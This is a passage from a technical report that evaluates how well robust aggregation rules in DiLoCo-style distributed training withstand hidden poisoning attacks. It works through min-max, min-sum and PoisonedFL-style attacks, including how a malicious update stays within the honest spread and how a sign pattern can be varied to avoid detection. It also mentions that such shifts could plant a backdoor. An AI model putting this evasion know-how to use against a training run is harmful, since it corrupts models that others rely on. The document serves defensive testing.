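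| Deviations of the 10 honest workers | Honest spread s | Min-max limit | Min-sum limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of length 1, at right angles | 1 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| One of length 3, nine of length 1 | 1.34 | 1.62 | 2.72 |
| Two of length 3, eight of length 1 | 1.61 | 3.25 | 2.73 |
| Five at +d and five at −d, with d of length 1 | 1 | 1.73 | 1 |

A single unusual worker increases the min-max limit by more than half and almost triples the min-sum limit. A second one then doubles the min-max limit, because the two unusual workers are now the most distant pair. Either condition can be the stricter one, although Shejwalkar and Houmansadr describe min-sum as stricter. With 10 workers whose deviations are at right angles, min-sum becomes looser as soon as one deviation is about 15% longer than the rest. Min-max is looser when workers fall into opposing groups, as in the last row.

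Accumulation can make workers' deviations unequal even when they are nearly equal for single gradients. Suppose one worker in ten has unusual data, which add a fixed offset of length 0.3 to each of its gradients, at right angles to the common direction. For a single gradient with noise of length 1, the offset makes that worker's deviation only 4% longer than the others'. Over 100 steps, the noise grows to 10 and the offset to 30, so the deviation becomes more than three times as long as the others'. The table gives the resulting limits as multiples of the movement common to all workers, for a mean gradient of length 0.1.

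| H | Min-max, all alike | Min-max, one unusual worker | Min-sum, all alike | Min-sum, one unusual worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5 | 10.6 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 1.05 | 1.68 | 0.95 | 2.86 |
| 500 | 0.47 | 1.39 | 0.42 | 2.73 |

When all the workers are alike, the attacker's largest undetected shift keeps shrinking in relative terms as rounds get longer. One unusual worker is enough to stop this shrinking, and at H = 500 it makes the min-sum limit more than six times as large. Longer rounds still help compared with single gradients, but most of the benefit is reached by H = 100.

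Unequal speeds have a similar effect. An operator with mixed hardware may let each worker train for a fixed time instead of a fixed number of steps. A worker that is three times as fast then moves about 3μ, which is 2μ farther than the others, with √3 times the usual noise. Its deviation is about 2.6 times the usual length at R = 1 and rises to 4.8 times at R = 0.45, where the noise is smaller relative to μ but the extra distance is still 2μ.

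A particular rule can still reject an update that meets either condition. If two malicious workers join the ten honest ones in the first table and all deviations have length 1, Krum gives a min-max update a score of 14 and an honest one 16, so it picks the malicious update. If one deviation has length 3, the scores are 25 and 16, and Krum rejects the malicious update. The extra room matters most when the operator wants the unusual worker's data in the model, because a simple distance filter wide enough to admit that worker's update also admits a malicious one equally far away.

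An evaluator should compute the min-max and min-sum limits from the honest updates saved for each value of H, then recompute them without the most distant worker. If the limits drop sharply, s alone understates how far an attacker can shift the update undetected, and the cause may be that worker's data or hardware.

### Accuracy losses with 20% malicious workers

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tested the attacks on CIFAR-10 with 50 workers, Purchase with 80 and MNIST with 100, all with data from the same distribution. They also used FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters in which each of 3,400 workers holds one person's writing. For FEMNIST, the server drew 60 workers at random each round. In the main experiments, 20% of the workers were malicious. Each worker sent a single gradient, so these results do not directly measure the effect of accumulated updates.

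They compared four kinds of attacker, which differed in whether they knew the aggregation rule and whether they could see the honest gradients. Attackers who couldn't see them used gradients computed honestly on their own data instead. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy AlexNet, an older image classifier, lost on CIFAR-10. The first figure in each pair is for an attacker who could see the honest gradients, and the second is for one who couldn't.

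| Rule | Accuracy without attack | A Little Is Enough | Min-max | Min-sum | Attack tailored to the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 53.5% | 9.9 / 18.1 | 17.4 / 13.7 | 30.1 / 30.2 | 43.6 / 43.1 |
| Multi-Krum | 67.6% | 20.5 / 19.7 | 27.8 / 31.7 | 30.8 / 30.4 | 36.8 / 35.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 67.7% | 22.8 / 19.4 | 41.6 / 38.7 | 33.5 / 27.9 | 45.8 / 45.0 |
| Median | 65.5% | 20.7 / 19.7 | 34.7 / 34.1 | 39.6 / 39.5 | 40.9 / 39.1 |

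Knowing the aggregation rule helped the attacker considerably against Krum, where the tailored attack reduced accuracy to about 10%, no better than guessing. Against the median, the tailored attack did almost no more damage than min-sum. Participants in an open run usually know the rule, so an operator should plan for the damage measured under the tailored attacks.

Letting the attacker see the honest gradients made little difference. Min-max even did more damage to multi-Krum without them, which Shejwalkar and Houmansadr attribute to random variation between runs. Each figure is an average of three runs, so gaps of a few points mean little. The difference is probably small because ten malicious workers with ordinary data can compute ten honest gradients of their own, which is a reasonable sample.

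Two attackers in an 8-worker DiLoCo run would have only their own two updates to work from, which would give them a limit of 1.22s for min-max and 0.71s for min-sum. When attackers have this little information, Krum accepts a shift of up to about 1.08s, so the min-max shift would be too large and the min-sum shift would be accepted. A lone attacker who sees only its own update has no distances to measure and can't use either method.

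The attacks' lead over A Little Is Enough is less impressive than it looks in the table, because a larger multiplier probably accounts for much of it. On CIFAR-10, the attackers who didn't know the rule used the negative standard deviation as their direction, which made min-max essentially A Little Is Enough with a different multiplier and the opposite sign. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr calculated A Little Is Enough's multiplier, z, from the worker counts. With 10 malicious workers out of 50, z is 0.25 to 0.47, depending on the version of the formula, while min-max's multiplier is about 1 if the honest updates are alike. An evaluator who already tries values of z up to 2 will have covered most of this attack.

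Min-max also did worse than A Little Is Enough in several cases, mostly against Krum and Bulyan:

| Task and rule | A Little Is Enough | Min-max | Min-sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with VGG11 (a deeper classifier), Krum | 24.1 | 9.7 | 28.7 |
| MNIST, Krum | 12.4 | 0.1 | 28.5 |
| MNIST, Bulyan | 9.2 | 4.8 | 8.2 |
| FEMNIST, Bulyan | 32.0 | 20.1 | 40.0 |

(These are percentage points lost when the attacker could see the honest gradients.)

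Shejwalkar and Houmansadr explain that min-max searches a wider region than min-sum, so distance-based rules discard its updates more often. In the calculations above, this happens when at least two honest updates are unusually distant or when workers fall into opposing groups. Both conditions are plausible among 40 to 80 honest workers. The longer shift helps against rules that average many updates, and min-max was usually the stronger of the two attacks against the trimmed mean.

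The damage was smaller when the server used only a random 10 of the 50 CIFAR-10 workers each round. Min-max then lowered accuracy under the trimmed mean by 9.4 points instead of 41.6. In about a third of those rounds, the sample would have contained at most one malicious worker. DiLoCo-style runs usually keep the same workers from round to round, so the results with full participation are the closer comparison.

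### More uneven data, more damage

In a separate experiment, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr varied how unevenly they divided MNIST and Purchase among the workers. They tested multi-Krum and the median against five attacks: min-max, min-sum, A Little Is Enough, their own tailored attacks and an earlier tailored attack. The attackers couldn't see the honest gradients. Every attack did more damage as the data became more uneven. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr attribute this to malicious gradients being harder to tell from honest ones when the honest ones differ more.

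Local steps do not average out differences between the workers' data, so an operator who relies on a large H to reduce R could lose much of the benefit if those differences are large.

The FEMNIST experiment comes closer to showing how much damage an attack can do within that remaining spread. Each worker computed its gradient on all its data rather than on a random batch, so the spread came entirely from differences between the workers' datasets, much as it would at the end of a very long round. Min-max lowered multi-Krum's accuracy by 79.5 points, from 86.6% without an attack, and the trimmed mean's by 29.7 points. It lowered Krum's by only 0.1 points, though a tailored attack lowered it by 30. However, the server drew different workers each round, so the differences between them could average out over successive rounds, whereas they would persist with a fixed group of workers.

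The experiments with uneven data show that heterogeneity helps these attacks. Because they did not vary H, they do not show how quickly noise stops mattering as rounds get longer.

### Attempts to repeat the attacks with local training

*FedReview* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested min-max on accumulated updates and found that it did little harm, even when the server simply averaged all the updates. The experiments used Purchase and EMNIST, which is another set of handwritten characters. The server drew 10 of 100 workers each round, and each worker trained for five passes over its data. The dataset and batch sizes imply about 80 local steps on Purchase and 180 on EMNIST, which is in the range that DiLoCo-style runs use.

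Zheng and colleagues point out that with the reversed average, min-max sends −εx̄, where ε changes from round to round. On Purchase, ε varied between −1 and 2. When ε is negative, the malicious update points in the honest direction and helps training. They found that the attack did serious damage only when ε was above 2.

The small number of workers can explain this upper limit. Noise alone makes the average of h honest updates about s/√h long, and the min-max shift is s√(1 + 1/h). Dividing the shift by that length gives √(h + 1), so ε can be at most √(h + 1) − 1 when honest updates are alike. With 8 honest workers, the average number per round here, the limit is exactly 2. Under a plain mean, two malicious workers sending −2x̄ alongside eight honest ones would still leave 40% of the honest progress. Long rounds may have reduced ε below this limit, but the limit would apply to single gradients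 too.

The result is therefore weaker evidence that long rounds are safe than it first appears. It also seems to concern only the reversed average, the least effective of the three directions against multi-Krum on CIFAR-10. When Zheng and colleagues set ε = 5 by hand, accuracy on Purchase fell from 82% to 14% under multi-Krum, from 85% to 38% under the median and from 85% to 52% under the trimmed mean. These updates were longer than min-max would allow, so its failure did not show that the rules were safe. Some of the damage probably came from rounds with more malicious workers than usual, since about a third of the random samples would have contained three or more.

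*SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares single gradients with short local training in a benchmark of many attacks and defences. It describes the local training as five epochs, but in its pseudocode an epoch is one step on one batch, so H was probably 5. The table shows the accuracy lost in percentage points, averaged over all the defences.

| Data | Min-max, H = 1 | Min-max, local training | Min-sum, H = 1 | Min-sum, local training |
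|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, evenly divided | 9.7 | 7.1 | 9.0 | 7.5 |
| MNIST, unevenly divided | 66.1 | 56.2 | 67.7 | 66.9 |
| CIFAR-10, evenly divided | 7.6 | 1 or less | 7.9 | 1 or less |
| CIFAR-10, unevenly divided | 13.1 | about 1 | 12.4 | 1 to 2 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that attacks of this type work better on single gradients, because the server aggregates more often and the malicious shifts accumulate. However, the share of malicious workers also fell, apparently from 24 of 50 to 4 of 20, which alone could explain why the attacks almost stopped working on CIFAR-10. The smaller share also makes the result on unevenly distributed MNIST data more worrying, because min-sum did as much damage as before with less than half the share of malicious workers. Lasting differences between workers would explain this if they continue to give attackers room to hide their shifts, though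 it is strange that uneven data made so little difference on CIFAR-10.

Not every attack weakened with local training. On evenly divided MNIST, accuracy under A Little Is Enough was 88.7% with single gradients and 53.1% with local training. On CIFAR-10, random noise and simple sign reversal did far more damage than min-max and min-sum, averaged over the defences. An evaluator should therefore test crude attacks as well as sophisticated ones.

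### Better directions within the same distance

Later attacks mostly keep a distance limit and improve the direction. *DISBELIEVE* (Joshi, Upadhya and colleagues, 2023) averages the malicious workers' honestly trained models, then trains the result to increase the loss while keeping its distance from that average below the largest distance between any two of those models. This finds a direction that harms the particular model, which none of the three fixed directions can guarantee. *Denial-of-Service or Fine-Grained Control* (2023) also adjusts a model directly, lowering its accuracy while changing it as little as possible.

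Joshi and colleagues report that the attack in *DISBELIEVE* does more damage than min-max or A Little Is Enough, reducing classification performance by up to 28%. In one experiment, on chest X-rays, 4 of 10 workers were malicious and each worker made a full pass over its data, up to about 1,200 local steps, between synchronisations. Hidden attacks can therefore work on updates from very long rounds. The comparison with min-max isn't quite even, because *DISBELIEVE* can allow a larger shift. For four models with deviations of equal size s at right angles, its limit is 1.41s from their average, while min-max would allow 1.12s.

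*XFED* (2026) still counts min-max and min-sum among the state-of-the-art attacks. Their main weakness, according to *PoisonedFL* (2024), is that the malicious workers coordinate within a round but not from one round to the next, so successive shifts can partly cancel. Zhao, Shi and colleagues make a similar criticism in *Good Gradients Poison Your Model* and choose malicious updates that point in similar directions from round to round.

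## Adding the hidden shift up over a whole training run

A filter that allows only a small shift per round can still let an attacker move the model a long way, because the shifts can add up. Take a run of 10,000 local steps with the values used earlier, a mean gradient of length g = 0.1 and noise of typical length σ = 1. A fifth of the workers are malicious (α = 0.2) and use A Little Is Enough with z = 1. The aggregator takes a plain mean, so each round's aggregate shifts by αzs, or 0.2s. If the shift points the same way every time, N local steps give a total of

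(N/H)·αzs = αzN·√(σ²/H + ζ²).

The table gives the results in units of the learning rate, with and without heterogeneity.

| H | Rounds | Shift per round, ζ = 0 | Total, ζ = 0 | Shift per round, ζ = 0.1 | Total, ζ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.2 | 2,000 | 0.2 | 2,010 |
| 100 | 100 | 2.0 | 200 | 2.8 | 283 |
| 500 | 20 | 4.5 | 89 | 11.0 | 219 |

Honest training moves the model a distance of Ng = 1,000 in every row. With single gradients, the hidden displacement is twice that distance. With 500 local steps, it is about a tenth of the honest distance without heterogeneity and a fifth with it.

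As rounds get longer, the shift per round grows but the total falls, because noise partly cancels within a round. Going from 1 to 500 local steps makes each shift 22 times as large but gives the attacker only 1/500 as many rounds. Lasting differences between workers do not cancel, so they add αzζN (200 here) to the total however long the rounds are.

The ratio of the total hidden displacement to the honest movement is αzR. For rules other than the mean, it is cR, where c is the shift in the rule's output as a multiple of s. For Krum, c is about 1.0, which makes every total in the table five times larger. At H = 500 with heterogeneity, the hidden displacement under Krum would be about 1,100, slightly more than the honest movement. Outer momentum scales the hidden displacement and the honest movement by the same factor, so the ratio doesn't change.

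The ratio can be much less favourable in practice. In the Streaming DiLoCo runs, R was above 4.4 for most of training. At 4.4, even a plain mean would let an attacker add a hidden displacement 88% as long as the honest movement.

### What would make longer rounds worse

If s grows as Hᵖ, the total scales as Hᵖ⁻¹, so it falls as H increases only if p is below 1. Independent noise gives p = 0.5 and lasting differences give p = 1, so longer rounds help the attacker only when p is above 1.

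Ridges in the loss can make the total hidden shift rise again at large H, because workers that start down opposite sides of a ridge keep moving apart. Suppose there is no heterogeneity, and 5% of the noise variance lies in directions where the gap between workers grows by 1% per step. The total is then 2,000 at H = 1, 210 at H = 100 and 917 at H = 500. An evaluator who tested only up to 100 local steps would see the total fall and miss the later rise.

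The total can also overstate the harm, because honest workers undo part of the displacement. In a direction where the loss is bowl-shaped and each local step closes 1% of the distance to the bottom, the model drifts away from the bottom until one round's correction equals one round's shift. If all the noise lies in such directions, the lasting offset is 20 at H = 1, 2.1 at H = 100 and 1.4 at H = 500. In flat directions nothing pulls the model back, so the displacement reaches the full total. Moving the model in these directions barely changes the training loss, but it could be a way to plant a backdoor.

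### κ-robustness and the error that remains

Convergence proofs rest on the same balance between shift and correction. Allouah and colleagues start from a property called (n, b, κ)-robustness, where b is the number of malicious workers the rule must withstand, written m so far. A rule A has this property if, for any n updates and every set S of n − b of them,

‖A(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄_S‖² ≤ κ · (average of ‖xᵢ − x̄_S‖² over S),

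where x̄_S is the average of the updates in S. The condition has to hold for every such set because the rule cannot know which workers are honest. The constant κ is the robustness coefficient introduced earlier, which is at least 1/3 for 20 workers with 4 malicious.

The proof then has three main steps:

1. After H local steps at learning rate γ, the mean squared distance of the honest workers' models from their average is at most γ²(3Hσ² + 18H²ζ²).
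2. By κ-robustness, the squared error in the aggregate is at most κ times that.
3. The honest movement in the round is about Hγ times the gradient. Dividing the squared error by (Hγ)² therefore converts it into an equivalent error in the gradient, κ(3σ²/H + 18ζ²).

The third step explains why the final error can shrink even though the honest spread grows with H.

With suitable learning rates, the average squared length of the gradient over a long run is at most 165κ(σ²/H + 6ζ²), plus terms that vanish as the number of rounds grows. Ignoring constants, this is the lasting error κ(σ²/H + ζ²). In the simple model of a round, σ²/H + ζ² equals g²R². The bound therefore does not rule out an attacker stalling training once the honest gradient is so short that κR² is around 1. Longer rounds postpone that point.

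The constants make the bound useless as a numerical forecast. With κ = 1/3, σ = 1 and ζ = 0.1, it allows a lasting gradient of length 7.6 at H = 1 and 1.8 at H = 500, but the whole honest gradient in the running example has length 0.1. An evaluator can use the bound only to see how the error depends on H.

Earlier work gives some reason to think that this dependence is right. According to Allouah and colleagues, it implies that no method in a broad class can reduce the error below the order of α(σ²/H + ζ²). The original proof covers single gradients, and they say it extends easily to local steps but do not write out the extension.

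### An older bound that grows with local steps

Data and Diggavi (2021), in *Byzantine-Resilient High-Dimensional SGD with Local Iterations on Heterogeneous Data*, proved a bound that points the other way. Their lasting error is proportional to

3Υ²/H + 11Hσ² + 36Hζ²,

where σ² is the noise variance of one batch gradient and Υ² limits the squared error of the aggregation rule. Υ² itself grows as H², so every term grows in proportion to H.

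Their aggregator divides each worker's movement by the learning rate but not by H, so it filters sums of gradients rather than averages. Summing does not by itself explain the growth, since the honest movement is also a sum. (As printed, the algorithm has a sign error that would move the model away from where the workers ended up.) *Byzantine-Resilient High-Dimensional Federated Learning* (Data and Diggavi, 2020), an earlier version with full proofs, shows two places where the argument loses a factor of H.

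One of the proof's loose bounds is on the noise. It limits the variance of a sum of H gradients to H²σ², which would be accurate if a worker made the same random error at every step, but independent errors give a variance of only Hσ².

The other is how the proof accounts for the aggregation error. It compares the error of a whole round with the progress of a single step, the one at which the workers synchronise. Suppose the gradient has length 0.1, H is 100 and the error in the summed gradients has length 1. Per unit of learning rate, honest training lowers the loss by about 100 × 0.1² = 1 during the round, and to first order the error can undo at most 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 of that. The inequality in the proof allows the error to undo about 1, which is all of the round's progress.

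Comparing the error with the whole round's progress removes one factor of H, so Hσ² and Hζ² become σ² and ζ². Treating the noise as independent removes another factor of H from the noise term, which leaves σ²/H + ζ². Allouah and colleagues obtained this form three years later.

The actual error can fall while its upper bound rises, so a bound that grows with H does not prove that longer rounds help attackers. Proving that would require constructing an attack whose damage grows with H, which Data and Diggavi did not attempt. Two of the three terms in their bound do not depend on the malicious share, so the bound would grow with H even with no attackers, and its growth cannot measure what attackers gain.

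The guarantee is also weak when there are few workers. Its probability of failure depends on the number of workers, and even for the 200 in the paper's experiment, 25 of them malicious, the formula gives at least about 62% per round. In that experiment, workers trained a small neural network on unevenly divided MNIST digits, and the proposed rule did better than the median, the trimmed mean and Krum under the attacks tested. H was 7 throughout, so the results don't show how damage changes with the length of a round.

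### Experiments with 5 to 35 local steps

Allouah and colleagues varied the number of local steps from 5 to 35. They trained small image classifiers on FEMNIST, where the data differ between workers, and on CIFAR-10, which was divided evenly between them. Both experiments had 150 workers, of which 30 were malicious on FEMNIST and 15 on CIFAR-10. In each round, the server sampled 26 or 29 workers, replaced each update with an average of its nearest neighbours, and combined the results with a trimmed mean.

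The malicious workers used four attacks: A Little Is Enough, inner-product manipulation, sign reversal, and "mimic", in which they all copy one honest worker to give its data too much weight. Under the stronger attacks, accuracy improved as the number of local steps rose. This is the most direct experimental evidence that accumulation can help the defender, but the experiment's design limits its relevance to DiLoCo.

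The number of rounds stayed fixed, at 500 on FEMNIST and 1,500 on CIFAR-10, so more local steps meant more computation. On FEMNIST, going from 5 local steps per round to 35 raised the total from 2,500 to 17,500. The local learning rate was 1/H, so a worker moved roughly as far in 35 steps as in 5. In effect, the experiment compared rounds in which workers moved similar distances but averaged over different amounts of data. Seven times as much data should reduce R by a factor of up to √7, or about 2.6, and a larger batch would have had much the same effect.

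An operator with a fixed budget of local steps faces a different choice, because longer rounds mean fewer rounds. If the learning rate is also set to 1/H, going from 5 to 35 local steps per round would cut the total honest movement to a seventh. The hidden displacement would shrink too, but the model would be much less trained.

Another weakness of the FEMNIST result is that the server sampled only 26 workers per round, while the paper's formula for a safe sample size gives 57 when 30 of 150 workers are malicious. In another FEMNIST experiment in the paper, with the same share of malicious workers, training failed when the server sampled fewer than 30. A few rounds with unusually many attackers could therefore have affected the accuracies. The CIFAR-10 experiment, with half as many attackers, did meet the sample size given by the formula.

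### Hundreds of steps at the full learning rate

The theory also requires a learning rate γ that shrinks as 1/H. With an outer learning rate of 1, Allouah and colleagues require γ to be at most 1/(36LH), where L is the largest curvature of the loss. A whole round of local training can then cover at most about 3% of the distance to the minimum, even in the direction of greatest curvature. Data and Diggavi set γ to 1/(8LH), which allows about 12%. Under either limit, the gradient hardly changes during a round, so H local steps behave like one step with a much larger batch.

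This stops being true at a fixed learning rate. In the bowl where each step closes 1% of the distance, the 2024 theorem covers rounds of at most two local steps, and a round of 500 steps exceeds the limit 180 times over. By the formula, going from 100 to 500 local steps would divide the squared lasting error by 5, but in the earlier calculation the offset fell only from 2.1 to 1.4, which divides its square by about 2. Lengthening the round further gains almost nothing, because by then the honest workers' spread has stopped growing and they have corrected nearly all of the previous shift.

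This failure of the theory is fairly harmless. On a ridge the failure is worse, because the workers keep moving apart. The theorem has two terms for this kind of drift, which grow roughly as γ²Hσ² and γ²H²ζ². They stay small when γ shrinks as 1/H, but grow with H when γ is fixed.

DiLoCo departs further from the assumptions because its workers use AdamW, which rescales every parameter's gradient. σ and ζ describe raw gradients, so they no longer describe the steps that workers take. A round of 500 steps at an ordinary learning rate can also move a worker to a region where the gradient is quite different. Neither the bounds nor the experiments with up to 35 steps cover that case.

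Data and Diggavi mention that the learning rate could be independent of H if all gradients had a known maximum length. They avoid this assumption because it automatically limits how much workers can differ, which hides the effect of heterogeneity. The assumption would also not by itself extend the result to AdamW.

### Shifts that agree from round to round

The totals so far assume that the attacker pushes in the same direction every round, so T equal shifts add up to T times the length of one shift. If the directions are unrelated, the shifts partly cancel, and the total is typically only √T times that length. The next table compares the two cases for the same 10,000-step run.

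| H | Same direction, ζ = 0 | Unrelated directions, ζ = 0 | Same direction, ζ = 0.1 | Unrelated directions, ζ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 20 | 2,010 | 20 |
| 100 | 200 | 20 | 283 | 28 |
| 500 | 89 | 20 | 219 | 49 |

When the directions are unrelated, longer rounds do not reduce the total shift. With heterogeneity they increase it, because the shifts are larger and there are fewer of them to cancel out. An attacker who kept to one direction would produce a larger total at every H, and the largest with single gradients. An evaluator who tested only attacks with unrelated directions could therefore wrongly conclude that long rounds are more dangerous.

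Unrelated shifts are also relatively harmless. With 25 workers, the random error in an honest average is s/√25 = 0.2s per round. The attack here adds a shift of the same length, so it roughly doubles a variance that training already tolerates.

Published attacks fall between these extremes. In *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, which introduced PoisonedFL, Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) measured how often the entries of a malicious update change sign from one round to the next. They trained on MNIST, aggregated updates with a trimmed mean, and added one fake worker for every five honest ones. Under MPAF, an attack that steers the model towards a randomly chosen one, more than 35% of the signs always flipped. Under an attack that tailors its updates to the aggregation rule, about 10% flipped for nearly the first 1,000 rounds, but more than 40% did during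 roughly the last 1,500.

If each sign flips independently with probability f and the entries keep their size, the total over many rounds is about √((1 − f)/f) times what unrelated directions would give. Over 100 rounds, this works out as follows:

| Signs flipping each round | Total, in lengths of one shift |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 35% | 14 |
| 40% | 12 |
| 50% (unrelated) | 10 |

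Even at a flipping rate of 10%, the attacker loses most of the possible displacement, and at 40% the shifts add up little better than random ones. A real attack could achieve more displacement than this if the same few parameters do most of the flipping, since the others would then keep moving steadily.

The tailored attack did serious damage while its flipping rate was low, and the model recovered as the rate rose. Xie, Fang and Gong conclude that the attack had begun to cancel itself out. The timing is consistent with this, but other things also change late in training. The attack pushes against the direction in which honest workers are moving the model, and that direction probably becomes noisier as training converges. The flipping may therefore result partly from a weak honest signal.

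PoisonedFL tests the idea more directly by choosing a random sign for each parameter at the start and keeping those signs for the whole run. The attacker needs no access to honest updates. The attacker uses the shared model's recent movement to decide how far to push each parameter, and sends shorter updates if the model does not seem to be moving in the chosen direction. Across five datasets, eight defences and plain averaging, the attack raised the error rate by 16 to 91 percentage points. In 29 of the 45 combinations, the final model did about as badly as random guessing or worse.

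These results support keeping a constant direction, but the runs were very different from DiLoCo. By default there were 1,200 honest workers, each making one pass over its data per round. On MNIST a worker had about 50 images, so H was at most about 50, and lower if batches contained several images. Xie, Fang and Gong report that the attack also works with more passes. Its advantage over attacks that pick an unrelated direction each round grows with the number of rounds. In the calculation above, keeping one direction makes the total shift 100 times longer over 10,000 rounds but only 4.5 times longer over 20.

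A run with few rounds also gives the attacker less time to adjust. PoisonedFL checks over a 50-round window whether its updates are getting through, and the original DiLoCo run had only 128 rounds. An attacker could shorten this window, since the signs of millions of parameters give plenty of evidence even over a few rounds.

With its published settings, PoisonedFL may not stay within the honest spread, because its updates start at eight times the length of the previous round's aggregate. If seven honest workers share almost no signal, their average has a length of about s/√7, so the first malicious updates would be about 3s long and many distance filters would reject them. To measure what a constant direction adds to a hidden attack, an evaluator should therefore limit the length of the malicious updates to the allowed shift measured for the rule.

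An attacker that pushes in the same direction every round leaves a pattern that a defender with records of past rounds could look for. The attacker can make this pattern harder to spot by starting each round from the same fixed set of signs and reversing a new random 10% of them, which still keeps 80% of the total displacement.

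## Testing an aggregation rule on an infrequently synchronised run

The calculations so far predict how far a hidden attack can shift one aggregate and how the shifts add up, but only a test run shows how honest workers respond once the model has moved. There appears to be no published test of A Little Is Enough, inner-product manipulation or min-max on DiLoCo-style pretraining, although a limited search could have missed one. For now, evaluators have to run the test themselves, and a small language model is a sensible place to start.

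### A test matrix

One test could train a model with 38 million parameters on eight honest workers and two malicious ones. Each honest worker takes 30,000 local steps on batches of 8,192 tokens, so the honest workers process about 2 billion tokens in every run. With H = 1, 30, 100 and 500 local steps per round, that gives 30,000, 1,000, 300 and 60 rounds. Keeping the tokens equal avoids the problem in Allouah and colleagues' experiment, where longer rounds also meant more training. At H = 1, workers should still take an AdamW step and the aggregator should still use outer momentum, so that only the length of the round changes.

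The test compares the plain mean, a trimmed mean that drops the two highest and two lowest values, the geometric median, and Multi-Krum averaging eight updates. The simulated attackers see all the honest updates and recompute the honest average, the standard deviations and the min-max distance limit in each round. They use A Little Is Enough with the same sign throughout the run, inner-product manipulation, or min-max in its sign direction. For each attack, they try several lengths up to the limit and send the one that harms the aggregate most. A shift carried over from H = 1 would be far too small at H = 500, where s is 22 times larger in the simple model without heterogeneity.

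| Part of the test | Settings | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Tune inner and outer learning rates, plain mean | 4 values of H × 9 pairs of rates × 1 seed | 36 |
| Retune the outer rate for the other rules | 4 values of H × 3 rules × 3 rates × 1 seed | 36 |
| Eight honest workers alone | 4 values of H × 4 rules × 3 seeds | 48 |
| Eight honest workers and two benign copies | 4 values of H × 3 rules × 3 seeds | 36 |
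| Three hidden attacks | 4 values of H × 4 rules × 3 attacks × 3 seeds | 144 |
| One crude attack | 1 value of H × 4 rules × 3 seeds | 12 |
| Total | | 312 |

The benign copies are two extra messages equal to the honest average. They cannot change a plain mean, so that rule needs no separate runs with them, though one is a useful check for bugs. Each run takes about 4.5 × 10¹⁷ operations. An accelerator that sustains 2 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would finish a run in under 40 minutes and the whole matrix in about 195 hours, plus aggregation time, which is considerable at H = 1. A smaller matrix with only H = 1, the planned H, the plain mean and the planned rule needs 84 runs.

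The test includes a crude attack because hidden attacks alone would probably favour the plain mean. If honest deviations are equally long and at right angles to each other, the min-max limit for eight honest workers is 1.06s. An attacker within that limit can move the plain mean by about 0.21s, the geometric median by 0.24s, Multi-Krum by 0.27s and the trimmed mean by 0.28s. The robust rules do slightly worse than the plain mean here, and do better only when the attacker sends a very large update.

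### What to record

Validation loss is the main outcome, but the unattacked loss will differ between values of H, which makes raw differences hard to compare. Converting each difference into tokens helps. If an attacked run of 2 billion tokens ends at a loss that the unattacked run reached after 1.5 billion, the attack wasted a quarter of the training.

The evaluator should also record the inner product of the aggregate with the honest mean, divided by the squared length of the honest mean. A value of 1 means full progress along the honest direction, 0 means none, and a negative value means movement in the opposite direction. The honest mean must come from separate simulated workers, as before. Using eight of them in ten rounds of each run adds about 17% to the training compute at H = 500 and 3% at H = 100.

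R should be computed from the honest updates in the attacked run itself, because an attack may push the model to a point where honest updates differ more.

Multi-Krum discards two of the ten updates in every round. If it chose at random, it would discard 0.4 malicious and 1.6 honest updates on average, so a lower malicious average means that it removes attackers' updates less often than chance would. The evaluator should note which honest workers' updates it discards, because discarding the same worker's update every round excludes that worker's data from training. For the trimmed mean, the evaluator should record the proportion of parameters for which it drops each worker's value. The geometric median is a weighted average of all the updates, so the evaluator can record the weights.

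### Controls

*Byzantine-Robust Muon* (Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik, 2026) shows experimentally why these controls are necessary. It studies Muon, an optimiser that rescales each weight matrix's momentum so that the update has about the same strength in every independent direction. The image experiments used 25 workers, 5 of them malicious in the attacked runs, and divided the CIFAR-10 photographs very unevenly. The table shows accuracy with Muon when the malicious workers sent −0.1 times the honest average.

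| Rule | No attack | Inner-product manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 89.2% | 88.8% |
| Geometric median | 88.0% | 83.9% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 70.3% | 60.3% |
| Krum | 54.9% | 22.7% |

(The server averaged messages in random pairs before applying each rule.)

Under attack, the coordinate-wise median scored 29 points below the unattacked mean. Switching to the median accounts for 19 of those points and the attack for 10. The plain mean lost less than half a point under attack. Without an unattacked run using the median, an evaluator would blame the attack for the whole 29-point loss and might not notice that the defence caused more of it than the attack did.

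The number of honest workers also has to be the same with and without an attack. In Malinovsky and colleagues' first language-model runs, nine honest workers trained the model when there was no attack and seven when there was. Muon's perplexity rose from 2.55 to about 2.7 under three quite different attacks, and to 2.99 under a fourth. Later runs used seven honest workers throughout, with two benign copies when there was no attack. In these runs, sending −5 times the honest average raised perplexity only from 1.875 to 1.876. Sending −1 times the average had apparently done far more harm in the first runs. The later runs were longer and used a different learning rate, but the difference suggests that the two missing workers caused much of the original increase.

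Benign copies keep the number of messages and the honest computation the same, so the control and the attack differ only in the content of the two extra messages. But the copies are more helpful than real honest workers because they contain no noise of their own. Krum would often pick a copy and behave like a plain mean, much as a malicious update near the average improved Krum in the *FedSECA* experiment on satellite images. The matrix therefore also includes runs with eight honest workers alone, which measure how much the rule itself harms training. The runs with copies are the baseline for the attack.

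The learning rates need retuning for each H, on unattacked runs and with seeds that the main comparison doesn't use. A rate that suits H = 1 may be much too high at H = 500, and the evaluator could then mistake poor training for vulnerability. Tuning under attack can hide vulnerability, because a lower outer rate shrinks the malicious shift along with the honest progress. If the best rate is at the edge of the range tested, the range is too narrow. This happened with plain gradient descent in the later language-model runs, so its weak results there may partly reflect the tuning.

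The attacked run and its control should use the same seeds, so that the evaluator can compare them in pairs. With three pairs, a 95% confidence interval extends about 2.5 standard deviations of the paired differences on either side of the mean difference, and with five pairs about 1.2. Two extra seeds therefore halve the uncertainty, but they are needed only when the comparison is close.

### Signs of a misleading result

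If Multi-Krum discards both malicious updates in every round, the attack isn't hidden, and the result shows only that the filter stops conspicuous updates. The attackers should then try smaller shifts.
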